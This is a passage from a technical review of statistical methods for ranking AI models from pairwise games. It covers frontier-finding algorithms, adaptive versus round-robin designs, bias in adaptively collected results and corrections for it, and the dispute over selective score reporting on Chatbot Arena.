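2. The algorithm calculates how clearly each model is on or off the frontier. If X has scores of 60% and 40% and Y has 70% and 55%, Y leads by 10 and 15 points. X is then off the frontier by a gap of at least 10 points, the smaller of the two leads.
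3. It settles the model with the largest gap, if that gap is above a threshold, and recalculates the others. It repeats this until no remaining gap is large enough.
4. It then halves the threshold, collects enough new games to bring each unsettled model to roughly four times its previous total, and returns to step 2.

Shan and colleagues prove that the algorithm's result is correct with at least the chosen probability if the Bradley-Terry model holds for each capability. They tested the algorithm by drawing repeatedly from recorded human votes in three datasets, treating categories such as coding and mathematics as the capabilities. It found the correct frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset. The same method without early settling took 4 to 17 times as many comparisons. Choosing pairings evenly and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths took 1.2 to 18 times as many. In simulations where all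 the weaker models were equally hard to rule out, settling models early gave almost no advantage.

Most tests that use whole games could not achieve these savings. With ten models, two capabilities and an allowed error of 5%, the standard settings require 5,620 games before the algorithm can settle even a gap of 50 percentage points. Settling a gap of 25 points takes 24,520 games if no model has been settled earlier. An evaluator with a few thousand games could still estimate the frontier, but without this guarantee.

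The frontier also becomes less selective as the number of capabilities grows, because a model that is unbeaten on just one capability is on it. In a dataset of votes on search answers with nine categories, five of the eight models were on the frontier. Every group of models has a frontier, however weak the models are, so being on it does not mean a model is dangerous. An evaluator who is worried about a particular level of any one capability should set a threshold for each capability and give the most games to the models closest to those thresholds.

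## How many games adaptive designs save

Adaptive designs, which use earlier results to choose the next games, are worthwhile only if they beat an even schedule with the same number of games. Many published savings do not show this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared rankings fitted to a small share of the available preferences with rankings fitted to all of them, but an evenly sampled share of the same size might have done equally well. Two studies of Swiss pairing, one on jokes and one on simulated counselling, have the same limitation because they measured savings against a full round-robin. Studies that compare several designs under the same conditions provide better evidence.

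### A comparison of 17 methods

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared 17 ways of ranking AI agents across many tasks. Every method runs in the same loop:

1. Choose a task and two agents.
2. Run both agents on the task and record their scores.
3. Update the ranking of all the agents.
4. Measure the error of the ranking, then start the next round.

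For m agents, of which the evaluator cares about the top k, the error is

w × (share of the true top k missing from the reported top k) + (1 − w) × (share of pairs within the true top k in the wrong order),

where w = (m − k)/(m − 1). If k is 1, only finding the best agent counts. If k equals m, only the order counts. With eight agents and k = 3, w is 5/7, so a ranking with one wrong agent in its top three and no other mistake has an error of 5/7 × 1/3 = 0.24. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over all rounds, which rewards methods that find a good ranking early.

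Lanctot and colleagues' synthetic data has eight agents and 50 tasks. Each task has its own ranking of the agents, drawn at random around a true overall ranking. Each pair of agents that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by φ. At φ = 0.3 most tasks' rankings nearly agree with the true one, and at φ = 0.6 they vary much more. For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated eight players' scores on 57 Atari video games, using the published averages and standard deviations of those players' scores.

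The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds for seven of the methods.

| Method | Choice of agents | φ = 0.3, top 3 | φ = 0.3, full order | φ = 0.6, top 3 | Atari, top 3 | Atari, full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Random | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Upper-confidence bandit | Adaptive | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.074 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | Random | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
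| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Random | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| KemenyEl (dueling bandit) | Random | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Maximal lotteries (voting) | Adaptive | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Proportional representation | Random | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Lanctot and colleagues call Elo a consistently reliable choice. It was never the best method, but it never failed badly. Ranking by average score did very well on the synthetic data but worst of all on Atari, where its error was about the same as having one wrong agent in the top three throughout. Scores from different video games are hard to average sensibly, whereas Elo uses only which agent scored higher. Nash averaging also did badly. Here it sets the agents against an imaginary opponent who picks the tasks, favouring those on which agents score poorly, and these can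 be unrepresentative.

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each agent a rating, then adjusts the ratings to minimise a smoothed count of the results that contradict them. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best possible ratings put it first. On Atari, the method's average error for the top three agents was about 40% lower than Elo's. However, the Atari data has no independent true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the order that disagrees least, on average, with the rankings from the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a very similar measure of disagreement, so this choice of reference probably favours it.

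The study provides less evidence on choosing opponents. Twelve of the 17 methods, including Elo, Soft Condorcet Optimization and this version of KemenyEl, pick agents at random, so their results differ mainly because they turn scores into rankings differently. The upper-confidence bandit comes closest to testing adaptive selection, since it favours agents whose average score is high or still uncertain. On the synthetic data, it was about as good as random selection with average scores at finding the top three and worse at finding the full order, as one would expect from a design that concentrates on the leaders.

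The choice of tasks seemed to matter more. Proportional representation looks for a smaller set of tasks whose rankings represent the whole set. It had the lowest error when the tasks varied most, but its best setting kept all 50 tasks. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the gain may instead come from how it combines results: it averages each agent's scores within a task, then counts each task's ranking as a vote. On Atari, a setting that dropped 57% of the tasks raised the error for the top three from 0.045 to 0.123. This is a reason for an evaluator with many starting positions or attack scenarios to cover most of them.

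### The case for more even sampling

In *UNICBE*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should sample comparisons more evenly than random selection does. They study language models whose answers a judge compares in pairs. A model's apparent strength varies with the prompt and the opponent, but these deviations cancel out over the full set of comparisons. Yuan and colleagues prove that a partial set has the smallest expected error if it covers all the combinations equally, assuming that every deviation is equally variable. This supports even sampling for estimating each model's average result against the field, but does not show that it is the best way to find the strongest model or the most dangerous attacker.

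Random sampling spreads comparisons unevenly. If 105 pairings get an average of ten comparisons each, about seven of them will get five or fewer by chance. UniCBE corrects this by choosing the comparison with the highest product of three weights. The first is higher for pairings and model-prompt combinations that have had few comparisons, the second for pairings with uncertain win rates, and the third for models with few comparisons overall. The second weight uses earlier results, but removing the first hurt performance most.

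The main test of UniCBE used 15 models and 805 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and averaged results over 10,000 repetitions. UniCBE needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach an average win-rate error of about 1 percentage point. Chatbot Arena's uncertainty rule ranked second and random sampling third, while comparing models against a single reference opponent did far worse. With GPT-3.5 as a noisier judge, UniCBE still beat random sampling, but Arena's rule no longer did.

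A 17% saving on Game Arena's 2,200 chess games would be about 370 games, fewer than the 440 needed to add one more model. The saving over a round-robin would probably be even smaller, because a round-robin already balances the pairings.

When Yuan and colleagues started with 11 models and added another every 2,000 comparisons, UniCBE saved over 50% of the comparisons relative to random sampling. Random sampling is a weak baseline in this setting because, after the twelfth model arrives, only one in six random comparisons includes it. The rest are between models the evaluator has already measured. Playing the new model's games first would probably achieve much of the same saving.

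### Matching similar items

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports the largest savings. They simulated 100 items with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points and measured the correlation between estimated and true ratings. With about 550 comparisons, or 11 per item, Swiss pairing gave a higher correlation than random pairing with a Bradley-Terry fit. With 4,950 comparisons, enough for one full round-robin, the methods they tried at that budget gave similar results.

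They also tested a schedule that starts with random pairs and then switches to Swiss pairing. A half-and-half split worked best on average, and its random half can run before any results are in. But with about 550 comparisons, it did worse than random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit. The schedule itself may not be worse, because it was tested with ratings updated after each round instead of a Bradley-Terry fit.

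Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Repeated round-robins needed more than 15,000 to clearly beat it, and random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500. Swiss InfoGain therefore saved 83% and 86% of the comparisons, respectively.

These figures need confirmation. In the published pseudocode, Swiss InfoGain calculates p from the items' true values, which a real evaluator does not know. The Bradley-Terry baseline also stops after 20 small adjustments, probably too few to converge at the lowest budgets. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, both details would exaggerate the saving.

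Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated a judge comparing pairs from a set of 1,000 texts to decide which text in each pair was more biased. Matching texts with similar current ratings consistently gave a more accurate order than matching them at random. Using a Bradley-Terry fit instead of ratings updated after each comparison also consistently gave a more accurate order, and it requires no extra comparisons because it changes only the analysis.

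A full run had 24 rounds, or 12,000 comparisons, and reached a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true order. Another version dropped the top and bottom 20% of the remaining texts after the eighth round and every later one. It reached 0.89 with 4,759 comparisons, about 60% fewer, but about 4,000 of those came from the first eight rounds, before it had dropped any texts. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary schedule that stops after nine or ten rounds, which would use about as many comparisons.

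Haak and Schaer found a bigger saving by changing the format. The judge ranked 300 lists of ten texts each, which gave a correlation of 0.93 and was estimated to use the same resources as 1,500 pairwise comparisons. Each list implies 45 pairwise results, so the judge still supplied 13,500 of them, but with fewer resources per result. The nearest equivalent for games is a free-for-all that ranks several models at once.

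*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compared six rules for choosing pairs while keeping the scoring model the same. The simulations covered 5 to 25 items, 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five levels of noise, with 50 runs of each combination. At low to moderate noise, choosing the most uncertain pair recovered the order best and clearly beat random selection. At the highest noise, the best rule was to choose pairs to increase the spread of the estimated strengths relative to their uncertainty.

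### Why the results differ

As with Swiss pairing, adaptive designs save more games when there are more lopsided pairings to skip. In the simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, the better of two items separated by an average gap wins about 99% of the time at the second-highest noise level and 88% at the highest. Leading AI models are often much more evenly matched. The saving also depends on the number of items. With 1,000 texts, 12,000 comparisons cover at most 2.4% of the possible pairs, so it matters which pairs are chosen, whereas 450 games are enough to play every pairing of ten models ten times.

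Noise makes early results a poorer guide to which games to play next, which may be why Arena's rule lost its advantage with the weaker judge. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that replacing 30% of results with coin tosses did little harm at moderate noise. But that would reduce a 99% win rate only to about 84%, which still leaves a clear winner. It would reduce a 55% win rate to 53.5%, so the evaluator would need about twice as many games to detect the difference between the models.

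The error measure can also change which design looks best. A count of wrongly ordered pairs rises by the same amount whether the two models are nearly equal or far apart. Correlation with the true ratings falls much less when nearly equal models are swapped, and it tends to be high for any design if the field includes a few very weak models. Average win-rate error gives every pairing equal weight, so it favours designs that do not neglect any pairing.

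Finally, the studies differ in what they treat as the truth. Yuan and colleagues treated the complete set of judgements they sampled from as the truth, so the error falls to zero once a design has used them all, even if the judge was often wrong. The simulations by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, Haak and Schaer, and Jayasinghe and colleagues have a known true order, but they assume the chance of winning depends mainly on one strength per item. They therefore cannot show how much worse an adaptive design would perform if the models formed cycles.

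### Ordering models and measuring the gaps

A design can save many games in ranking the models but few in measuring the gaps between them. The four-model example from the first section, in which C beats D only 52% of the time, shows this difference.

| Goal | Round-robin | Neighbours only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 8,400 games | 2,800 games | 67% |
| Gaps between neighbours, to within 50 Elo points | 690 games | 610 games | 11% |

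The round-robin figures assume a Bradley-Terry fit. Nearly all the difficulty in finding the full order is in separating C from D, so an even schedule wastes most of its games. By contrast, each of the three gaps takes a similar number of games to measure, and the indirect evidence in a round-robin is almost as useful as direct games. Both savings are optimistic for an adaptive design because it has to use some games to find out which pairings matter.

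The published results fit this pattern. Haak and Schaer found their advantage in the accuracy of the order, as did Jayasinghe and colleagues. The correlation that Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos used depends on the gaps, but it would still be perfect if every estimated gap were twice its true size. Yuan and colleagues measured errors in the win rates themselves, and their saving with a fixed set of models was only 17%. In the joke tournament, matching similar models also did not narrow the rating intervals beyond what the number of comparisons alone would explain.

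Adaptive designs should therefore save a substantial share of games when an evaluator only needs to rank a large field of models that differ widely in skill. The evidence suggests that the saving is small for measuring the strengths of about ten similar models.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these comparisons used games between current language models. Even the Atari agents played alone, so no agent's behaviour could affect another's score.

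A direct test could have 12 current models play 400 games in each of their 66 pairings, or 26,400 games in all. That is fewer games than Game Arena's Werewolf test used, and it would give each win rate a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Researchers could then replay every design by drawing results at random, with replacement, from the recorded games. In the replay, the recorded win rates would be the exact true win rates, including any cycles. A second set of games with separate attackers and defenders would show whether the results also hold for worst cases.

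The replay should include a round-robin, random pairs, Swiss pairing, the D-optimal rule, successive rejects and sorting with a betting test. Each should have the same budgets, from about 500 to 5,000 games, and at least 1,000 repetitions. Where the goal is to estimate strengths, all the designs should use the same Bradley-Terry fit, so that differences in scoring are not mistaken for differences in pairing. The researchers should separately report errors in the ranking, the Elo gaps and the individual win rates, along with the chance of naming the wrong model as strongest. Repeating the replay with only the six models closest in strength would show how much of any saving comes from skipping weak ones.

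The most useful result would be the number of games a round-robin needs to perform as well as each adaptive design. If it needs only a fifth more, many evaluators would reasonably prefer it because its fixed schedule can run all at once, but if it needs twice as many, an adaptive design would usually be worth the wait between rounds. Game Arena's poker matches, which already cover every pairing of ten models, could provide a cheaper first test.

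## The bias that adaptive designs introduce, and how to correct it

An adaptive design can reduce the number of games needed, but its results can mislead an evaluator who analyses them as if they came from a fixed schedule. Average win rates tend to be too low. Fitted ratings tend to spread too far apart, which makes them look more reliable than they are. These errors shrink if every model keeps getting games. But when the models form a cycle, such as A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the ratings also depend on which pairings the evaluator chose, and playing more games does not remove this dependence.

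### Averages that come out too low

Suppose a model wins half its games, and the evaluator gives it a second game only if it wins the first. Half the time, the model loses the first game and finishes with an average of 0%. Otherwise it plays again and finishes with either 100% or 50%, which average 75%. Its expected average is therefore 37.5% rather than 50%. The result is too low because the test ends after a first loss, before another game can raise the average, while a first win leads to another game that tends to lower it.

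Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens with a wide range of adaptive rules. Their theorem covers a fixed total number of samples and any rule that meets two conditions:

1. If the rule would pick an option next, it would also pick that option if its average so far were higher and nothing else had changed.
2. When the rule does not pick an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks.

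Under these conditions, no option's expected average is above its true average. The two are equal only if the number of samples an option gets does not depend on its own results. With two options, the first condition is enough. For example, suppose the evaluator tries two options once each and gives a third try to whichever did better, with ties going to the first. The expected error for the first option is

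−½ × μ₁(1 − μ₁) × μ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true success rates. If both are 50%, each option has an expected average of 43.75%.

The theorem treats each option as having its own average, which fits a set of attackers facing one defender. Suppose ten attackers each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator drops the one with the fewest successes after 41 tries each. On average, the dropped attacker's observed success rate will be only about 38%, and it gets no further tries that could correct the estimate. In a safety test, this makes discarded attackers look less dangerous than they are.

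The leading attacker's observed rate will usually be too high, as with any observed maximum. Nie and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their theorem because the leader varies from run to run, and any particular option's average is still too low when averaged over all runs.

Stopping early can instead push averages up. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias is positive if sampling stops when an average crosses an upper limit. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of winning each game and stops playing after its first win, its expected observed win rate is 69%. Betting tests have the same problem. With the bets used in the ten-game example earlier, the test can stop in A's favour within 30 games only if A has won at least 73% of the games played. The test's stated error rate still holds, but A's share of wins at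 that point is a poor estimate of its true win rate.

More data removes the bias only for options that keep getting sampled. Nie and colleagues simulated a rule that always picks the option with the highest average so far. After 1,000 samples, the bias was still about a fifth of the standard deviation of a single sample, because the rule had stopped sampling some options after a few unlucky results. A rule that picked at random 10% of the time had almost no bias once there were many samples. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives general conditions under which averages of adaptively collected data converge to the true means.

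### Ratings that spread too far apart

Swiss pairing gives every model the same number of games, but it can still distort the ratings. Suppose all the models are equally good and one wins 12 of its 20 games by luck. With random opponents, its rating would be about 70 Elo points above average. But Swiss pairing matches it with other lucky models. If those opponents are rated 50 points above average, its rating will be about 120 points above average. Unlucky models get ratings that are too low in the same way.

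The best evidence on this effect comes from education. In comparative judgement, examiners decide which of two pieces of student work is better, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their decisions into a scale. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 items whose true strengths had a standard deviation of about 350 Elo points. Each item took part in 20 rounds, with either random or Swiss pairing. They tried three distributions of strength with each pairing method and ran 1,000 simulations for each of the six combinations.

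They also compared four penalties, adjustments that keep fitted strengths from becoming extreme. Each penalty slightly changes the total number of wins the fit has to reproduce.

| Penalty | Adjustment to an item's total wins |
|---|---|
| ε-adjustment | Depends on the share of its comparisons that the item won |
| α-adjustment | Depends on the item's predicted average chance of beating each of the others |
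| Dummy item | Adds a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item |
| Firth's method | Depends on how much information the comparisons carry about each strength |

All four penalties worked well with random pairing, but only the α-adjustment worked well with Swiss pairing. The other three overestimated strong items and underestimated weak ones.

The ε-adjustment, which is the usual choice in comparative judgement, fails because Swiss pairing keeps most items' shares of wins fairly close to 50%. Suppose a strong model wins 11 of 20 games against other strong models, and the fit predicts that it would beat the average member of the field 90% of the time. With a setting of 0.3, the ε-adjustment removes

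0.3 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.03 wins,

while the α-adjustment removes

0.3 × (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.24 wins.

Hamilton and Tawn then reanalysed judgements of 150 real English exam essays from a study that Vitello and Bramley (2017) describe in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. One group of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and a second group compared random pairs, with about 13. The first group also compared every possible pair among 20 of the essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted strengths, converted to Elo points.

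| Penalty | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 799 | – | 264 |
| Firth's method | 698 | 241 | 243 |
| ε-adjustment | 653 | 271 | 252 |
| Dummy item | 450 | 271 | 248 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 332 | 229 | 233 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 248 | 200 | 215 |

Without a penalty, the essays' estimated strengths were three times as spread out on the adaptive data as on the combined data. The α-adjustment came closest to correcting this, but it needed a higher setting than in the Swiss simulations, and that setting shrank the spread too much on the random data. The right setting depends on how adaptive the schedule is and how far apart the true strengths are, so an evaluator can't assume that a setting from another study will work.

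Hamilton and Tawn recommend a bootstrap correction, which measures the distortion by simulating the whole test again:

1. Fit strengths to the real results.
2. Treat those strengths as the truth and simulate a new test. Keep the first round of pairings, but let the scheduling rule choose the later rounds from the simulated results.
3. Fit strengths to the simulated results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 40 times in their study, and average the fitted strengths.
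5. Subtract the average distortion from the original strengths.

If a model has a rating of 200 and its simulated ratings average 230, the procedure has inflated its rating by about 30 points, so the corrected rating is 170. In 100 simulated tests for each combination of schedule and distribution, this correction reduced the bias to nearly zero, whichever penalty the original fit had used. The simulated ratings also provide a confidence interval for each model's rating.

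The bootstrap needs no extra games, so it adds almost no expense to evaluating AI models, but the evaluator must be able to rerun the scheduling rule exactly. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply the bootstrap to the real essays because they lacked the details of the adaptive algorithm. The bootstrap also simulates games from the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot correct errors caused by that model being wrong.

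Twenty comparisons per item is also far fewer than the 360 games each model would play in a ten-model round-robin with 40 games per pairing. The distortion should be much smaller with 360 games per model. It matters most when an evaluator has many models and can give each only a few dozen games.

Round-robins can also bias ratings, for a different reason. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) studied fits that limit how extreme a strength can be. In a simulation with 25 players and five games per pairing, the fit underrated the strongest players and overrated the weakest. The limit was set at the true range of strengths, so it cut off overestimates of the strongest players but not underestimates. Setting the limit somewhat wider than the true range removed most of the bias without making the ratings less accurate overall.

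### Reliability that looks too high

Researchers in comparative judgement often summarise the quality of a scale with a coefficient called scale separation reliability:

1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted strengths).

The reliability coefficient is meant to show how much of the variation in fitted ratings reflects real differences between models. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points and a typical standard error of 60, the coefficient is 0.84. If an adaptive schedule stretches the standard deviation to 300 and the standard error grows only to 80, the coefficient rises to 0.93, even though the evaluator has learned nothing more about the models.

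Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that an adaptive schedule could produce reliability coefficients above 0.8 from random data, whose true reliability is zero. According to Hamilton and Tawn, Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of the method, objected that these simulations did not represent real judgements. His objection led to the study of exam essays.

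In that study, the adaptive schedule produced a coefficient of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 (later revised to 0.84) when Vitello and Bramley used the all-play-all set to correct for how far the scale had stretched. The random schedule had a coefficient of 0.70 (later revised to 0.72). The adaptive schedule still looked more reliable after the correction, but it also had slightly more judgements per essay and different examiners. The scale from the random schedule correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's separate marks. The study confirms the inflation, but it is weak evidence about which schedule measured the essays better.

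*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the method from its developers' perspective. Their first large trial ranked 357 student portfolios using 3,416 judgements, less than 6% of the possible pairs, with a reported reliability of 0.95. After four Swiss rounds, the software tried to choose pairs in which the stronger portfolio had odds of about 2 to 1 of being preferred.

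The developers took the criticism seriously after a separate check in which two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability coefficient was again 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. The correlation between two independent rankings should be close to the reliability coefficient unless the teams have different standards. In two earlier studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

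The software team ran new simulations and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges could not easily distinguish the items. They recommended matching items at least 1.5 to 2.5 log-odds units apart (about 260 to 430 Elo points). They also advised against trusting the coefficient before 15 rounds at the smaller gap or 12 at the larger one. Bramley accepted that the smaller gap with 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptivity was still worthwhile. Kimbell replied that evaluators should treat adaptivity as a matter of degree.

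The information formula p(1 − p) gives Bramley's argument some support. A comparison at odds of 2 to 1 carries 89% of the maximum information, while one at a gap of 1.5 log-odds carries 60%. If items have a standard deviation of 1.9 log-odds, which Bramley considers realistic, randomly chosen pairs carry about 50% on average. The safer version of the method, at 60%, therefore gains only about a fifth over random pairing. At a gap of 2.5, a comparison carries 28%, which is worse than random. Adaptive pairing helps more when items differ more widely. In the team's simulations with very large differences, it reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

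*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) adds that the coefficient can also be too high when judges apply different standards, and tentatively recommends 41 comparisons per item. An evaluator of AI models can check reliability more directly by running the whole schedule twice independently and comparing the two sets of ratings.

### Ratings that depend on which pairings get played

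Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the evaluator never plays A against C, the Bradley-Terry fit multiplies the 4 to 1 odds from the other two pairings and gives A 16 to 1 odds of beating C. It predicts that A would win 94% of their games, but A would actually win 20%.

Adding games between A and C improves the prediction only gradually. The table shows the ratings that different schedules converge to, assuming each pairing's results exactly match its true win rate.

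| Games between A and C for every 100 in each other pairing | A's rating minus C's | Predicted win rate for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 482 | 94% |
| 10 | 349 | 88% |
| 25 | 222 | 78% |
| 50 | 106 | 65% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | −85 | 38% |

Playing a hundred times as many games in every pairing would leave the last two columns unchanged but narrow the confidence intervals, so the evaluator would become more certain of a rating gap that only reflects the schedule. Equal numbers of games give all three models the same rating, which fairly summarizes their average results but still predicts the wrong win rate in every pairing.

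An adaptive design might never reveal the mistake. Suppose an evaluator starts with games between A and B and between B and C, then follows the D-optimal rule, which picks the pairing with the highest p(1 − p) × V. After equal numbers of games in those two pairings, V is twice as large for A against C as for either of them, but p(1 − p) is only 0.055, compared with 0.16 for the others. The scores are therefore in the ratio 0.11 to 0.16, and the rule keeps choosing the other two pairings however long the test runs.

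Milder failures of the Bradley-Terry model have the same effect on a smaller scale. Evidence suggests that cycles are uncommon among the strongest language models, but an evaluator can't rely on that when the schedule leaves out the games that would reveal a cycle.

### What the likelihood argument protects

There is a well-known argument that choosing pairings from past results should make no difference to the analysis. Hamilton and Tawn set it out by splitting the probability of the whole record into two factors:

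(probability of the results, given the pairings) × (probability of the pairings, given the earlier results).

The first factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood. The second does not contain the unknown strengths, because the scheduler chooses pairings using only the earlier results. The strengths that maximise the first factor therefore also maximise the product. Two evaluators with identical results should compute identical ratings, even if one chose the pairings adaptively and the other at random.

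An evaluator can therefore use standard software to find the most probable strengths. A Bayesian analysis also remains valid, since the same prior beliefs and the same results lead to the same conclusions. But the ratings can still be wrong on average. Hamilton and Tawn point out that an adaptive schedule produces extreme sets of results more often. For example, suppose a model that wins half its games plays until its first win. If that win comes in the third game, the best estimate of its win rate is one in three under any stopping rule, yet over many repetitions these estimates average 69%.

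The argument also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the cycle above, evaluators with the same record would get the same ratings, but a different schedule would have produced a different record and different ratings.

Finally, the analysis has to include every result that influenced the schedule. If an evaluator chooses pairings after seeing trial games and then leaves those games out, the pairings reflect information about the models' strengths that is missing from the fit. Deleting a model's poor results afterwards is worse, because the remaining games no longer represent how it played.

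### Unequal sampling on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is the subject of a dispute about selective reporting of scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering about two million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

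The two sides disagree about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. Its note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences between the scores of 50 identical submissions. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

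Arena's figure is plausible for identical copies. With 3,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. A much larger gain would require real differences between the versions, and part of it would then be genuine, because the company would have found a version that voters prefer.

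Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference could be chance, as Arena objected, because the confidence intervals overlapped. But a company can exploit chance differences by publishing the higher score. With intervals of about 20 points either way, publishing the higher of two scores adds about 6 points on average.

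Some models also got far more votes than others. OpenAI's and Google's most heavily sampled models took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this uneven sampling makes some ratings more precise than others but does not raise them.

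Extra games can still help a company indirectly by giving it more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. Arena replied that the test built from its prompts uses an AI judge and does not represent votes on the live site. In an adversarial capability test, transcripts of past games could give developers a similar advantage.

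Removing models can distort the ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the official list of retired models had only 47. They simulated four models on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the votes from one kind to the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four, because the removed model's record reflected mainly the first kind of task. An evaluator who changes a game's rules or starting positions would have the same problem unless old and new models played under the new conditions.

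Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to return to its 2024 rule, which favours pairings with few votes or uncertain results, rather than give every pairing the same number of votes. The 2024 rule is also adaptive, but it does not favour any company.

### Reweighting and fresh games

According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (as of April 2026), the leaderboard corrects for unequal sampling by reweighting, so its scores are unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. The usual method weights each game by the inverse of the probability that its pairing was chosen. In the cycle example, suppose A and C play ten games and every other pair plays 100. Counting each A–C game ten times gives all three models the same expected rating, as a round-robin would.

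However, the ten games between A and C now strongly influence the result. The standard error of the gap between their ratings is about 60 Elo points, compared with about 27 if the evaluator had divided the same 210 games equally. Nie and colleagues found a similar loss of precision when they applied inverse-probability weights to bandit data. The weights removed the bias, but the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain averages.

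Reweighting also can't correct for a pairing that had no chance of being chosen. A newcomer can't play a model that has already retired, so Arena's guarantee can't cover those comparisons. Rules such as D-optimality always choose the pairing with the highest score, which leaves every other pairing with no chance at that step. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing some pairings at random throughout the test. With ten models and 2,000 games, drawing 20% of the pairings at random gives each of the 45 pairings about nine random games. No game then needs more than five times its normal weight. Nine games are too few to measure a win rate well, but they would almost certainly expose an error as large as predicting 94% when the truth is 20%.

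Nie and colleagues also tested two other corrections for averages. One takes two samples each time, using the first to decide what to sample next and keeping the second for the final estimate. This removes the bias, but it uses only half the data for estimation, and in most of their experiments the mean squared error rose by between 1% and 35%. The other correction calculates which true averages best explain the results, given the sampling choices made under the rule. It removed at least 82% of the bias in their main experiments and reduced the mean squared error, in some cases by more than half. But the evaluator has to know the exact rule and add some randomness to the choices during the test, so this method cannot correct results already collected without that randomness.

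Anytime-valid tests limit false conclusions about which model is better, but they do not correct the bias in the win rates or ratings that the evaluator reports alongside those conclusions.

When the evaluator needs an accurate number for only a few models, the simplest correction is to play fresh games. The evaluator uses the adaptive games to choose the models, then bases the final estimate only on a fixed number of new games, set in advance. With a budget of 1,000 games, an evaluator could spend 800 finding the most successful attacker and 200 measuring its success rate, which gives a 95% interval of at most 7 percentage points either way. Arena similarly marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. But if the earlier votes still count, the bias shrinks without disappearing. A score that was 11 points too high after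 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more.

To rank several finalists, the evaluator should use the fresh games for a small round-robin. With four finalists, 240 games allow 40 in each of the six pairings. The finalists' ratings no longer depend on the earlier schedule, and the evaluator can see whether the top models form a cycle.
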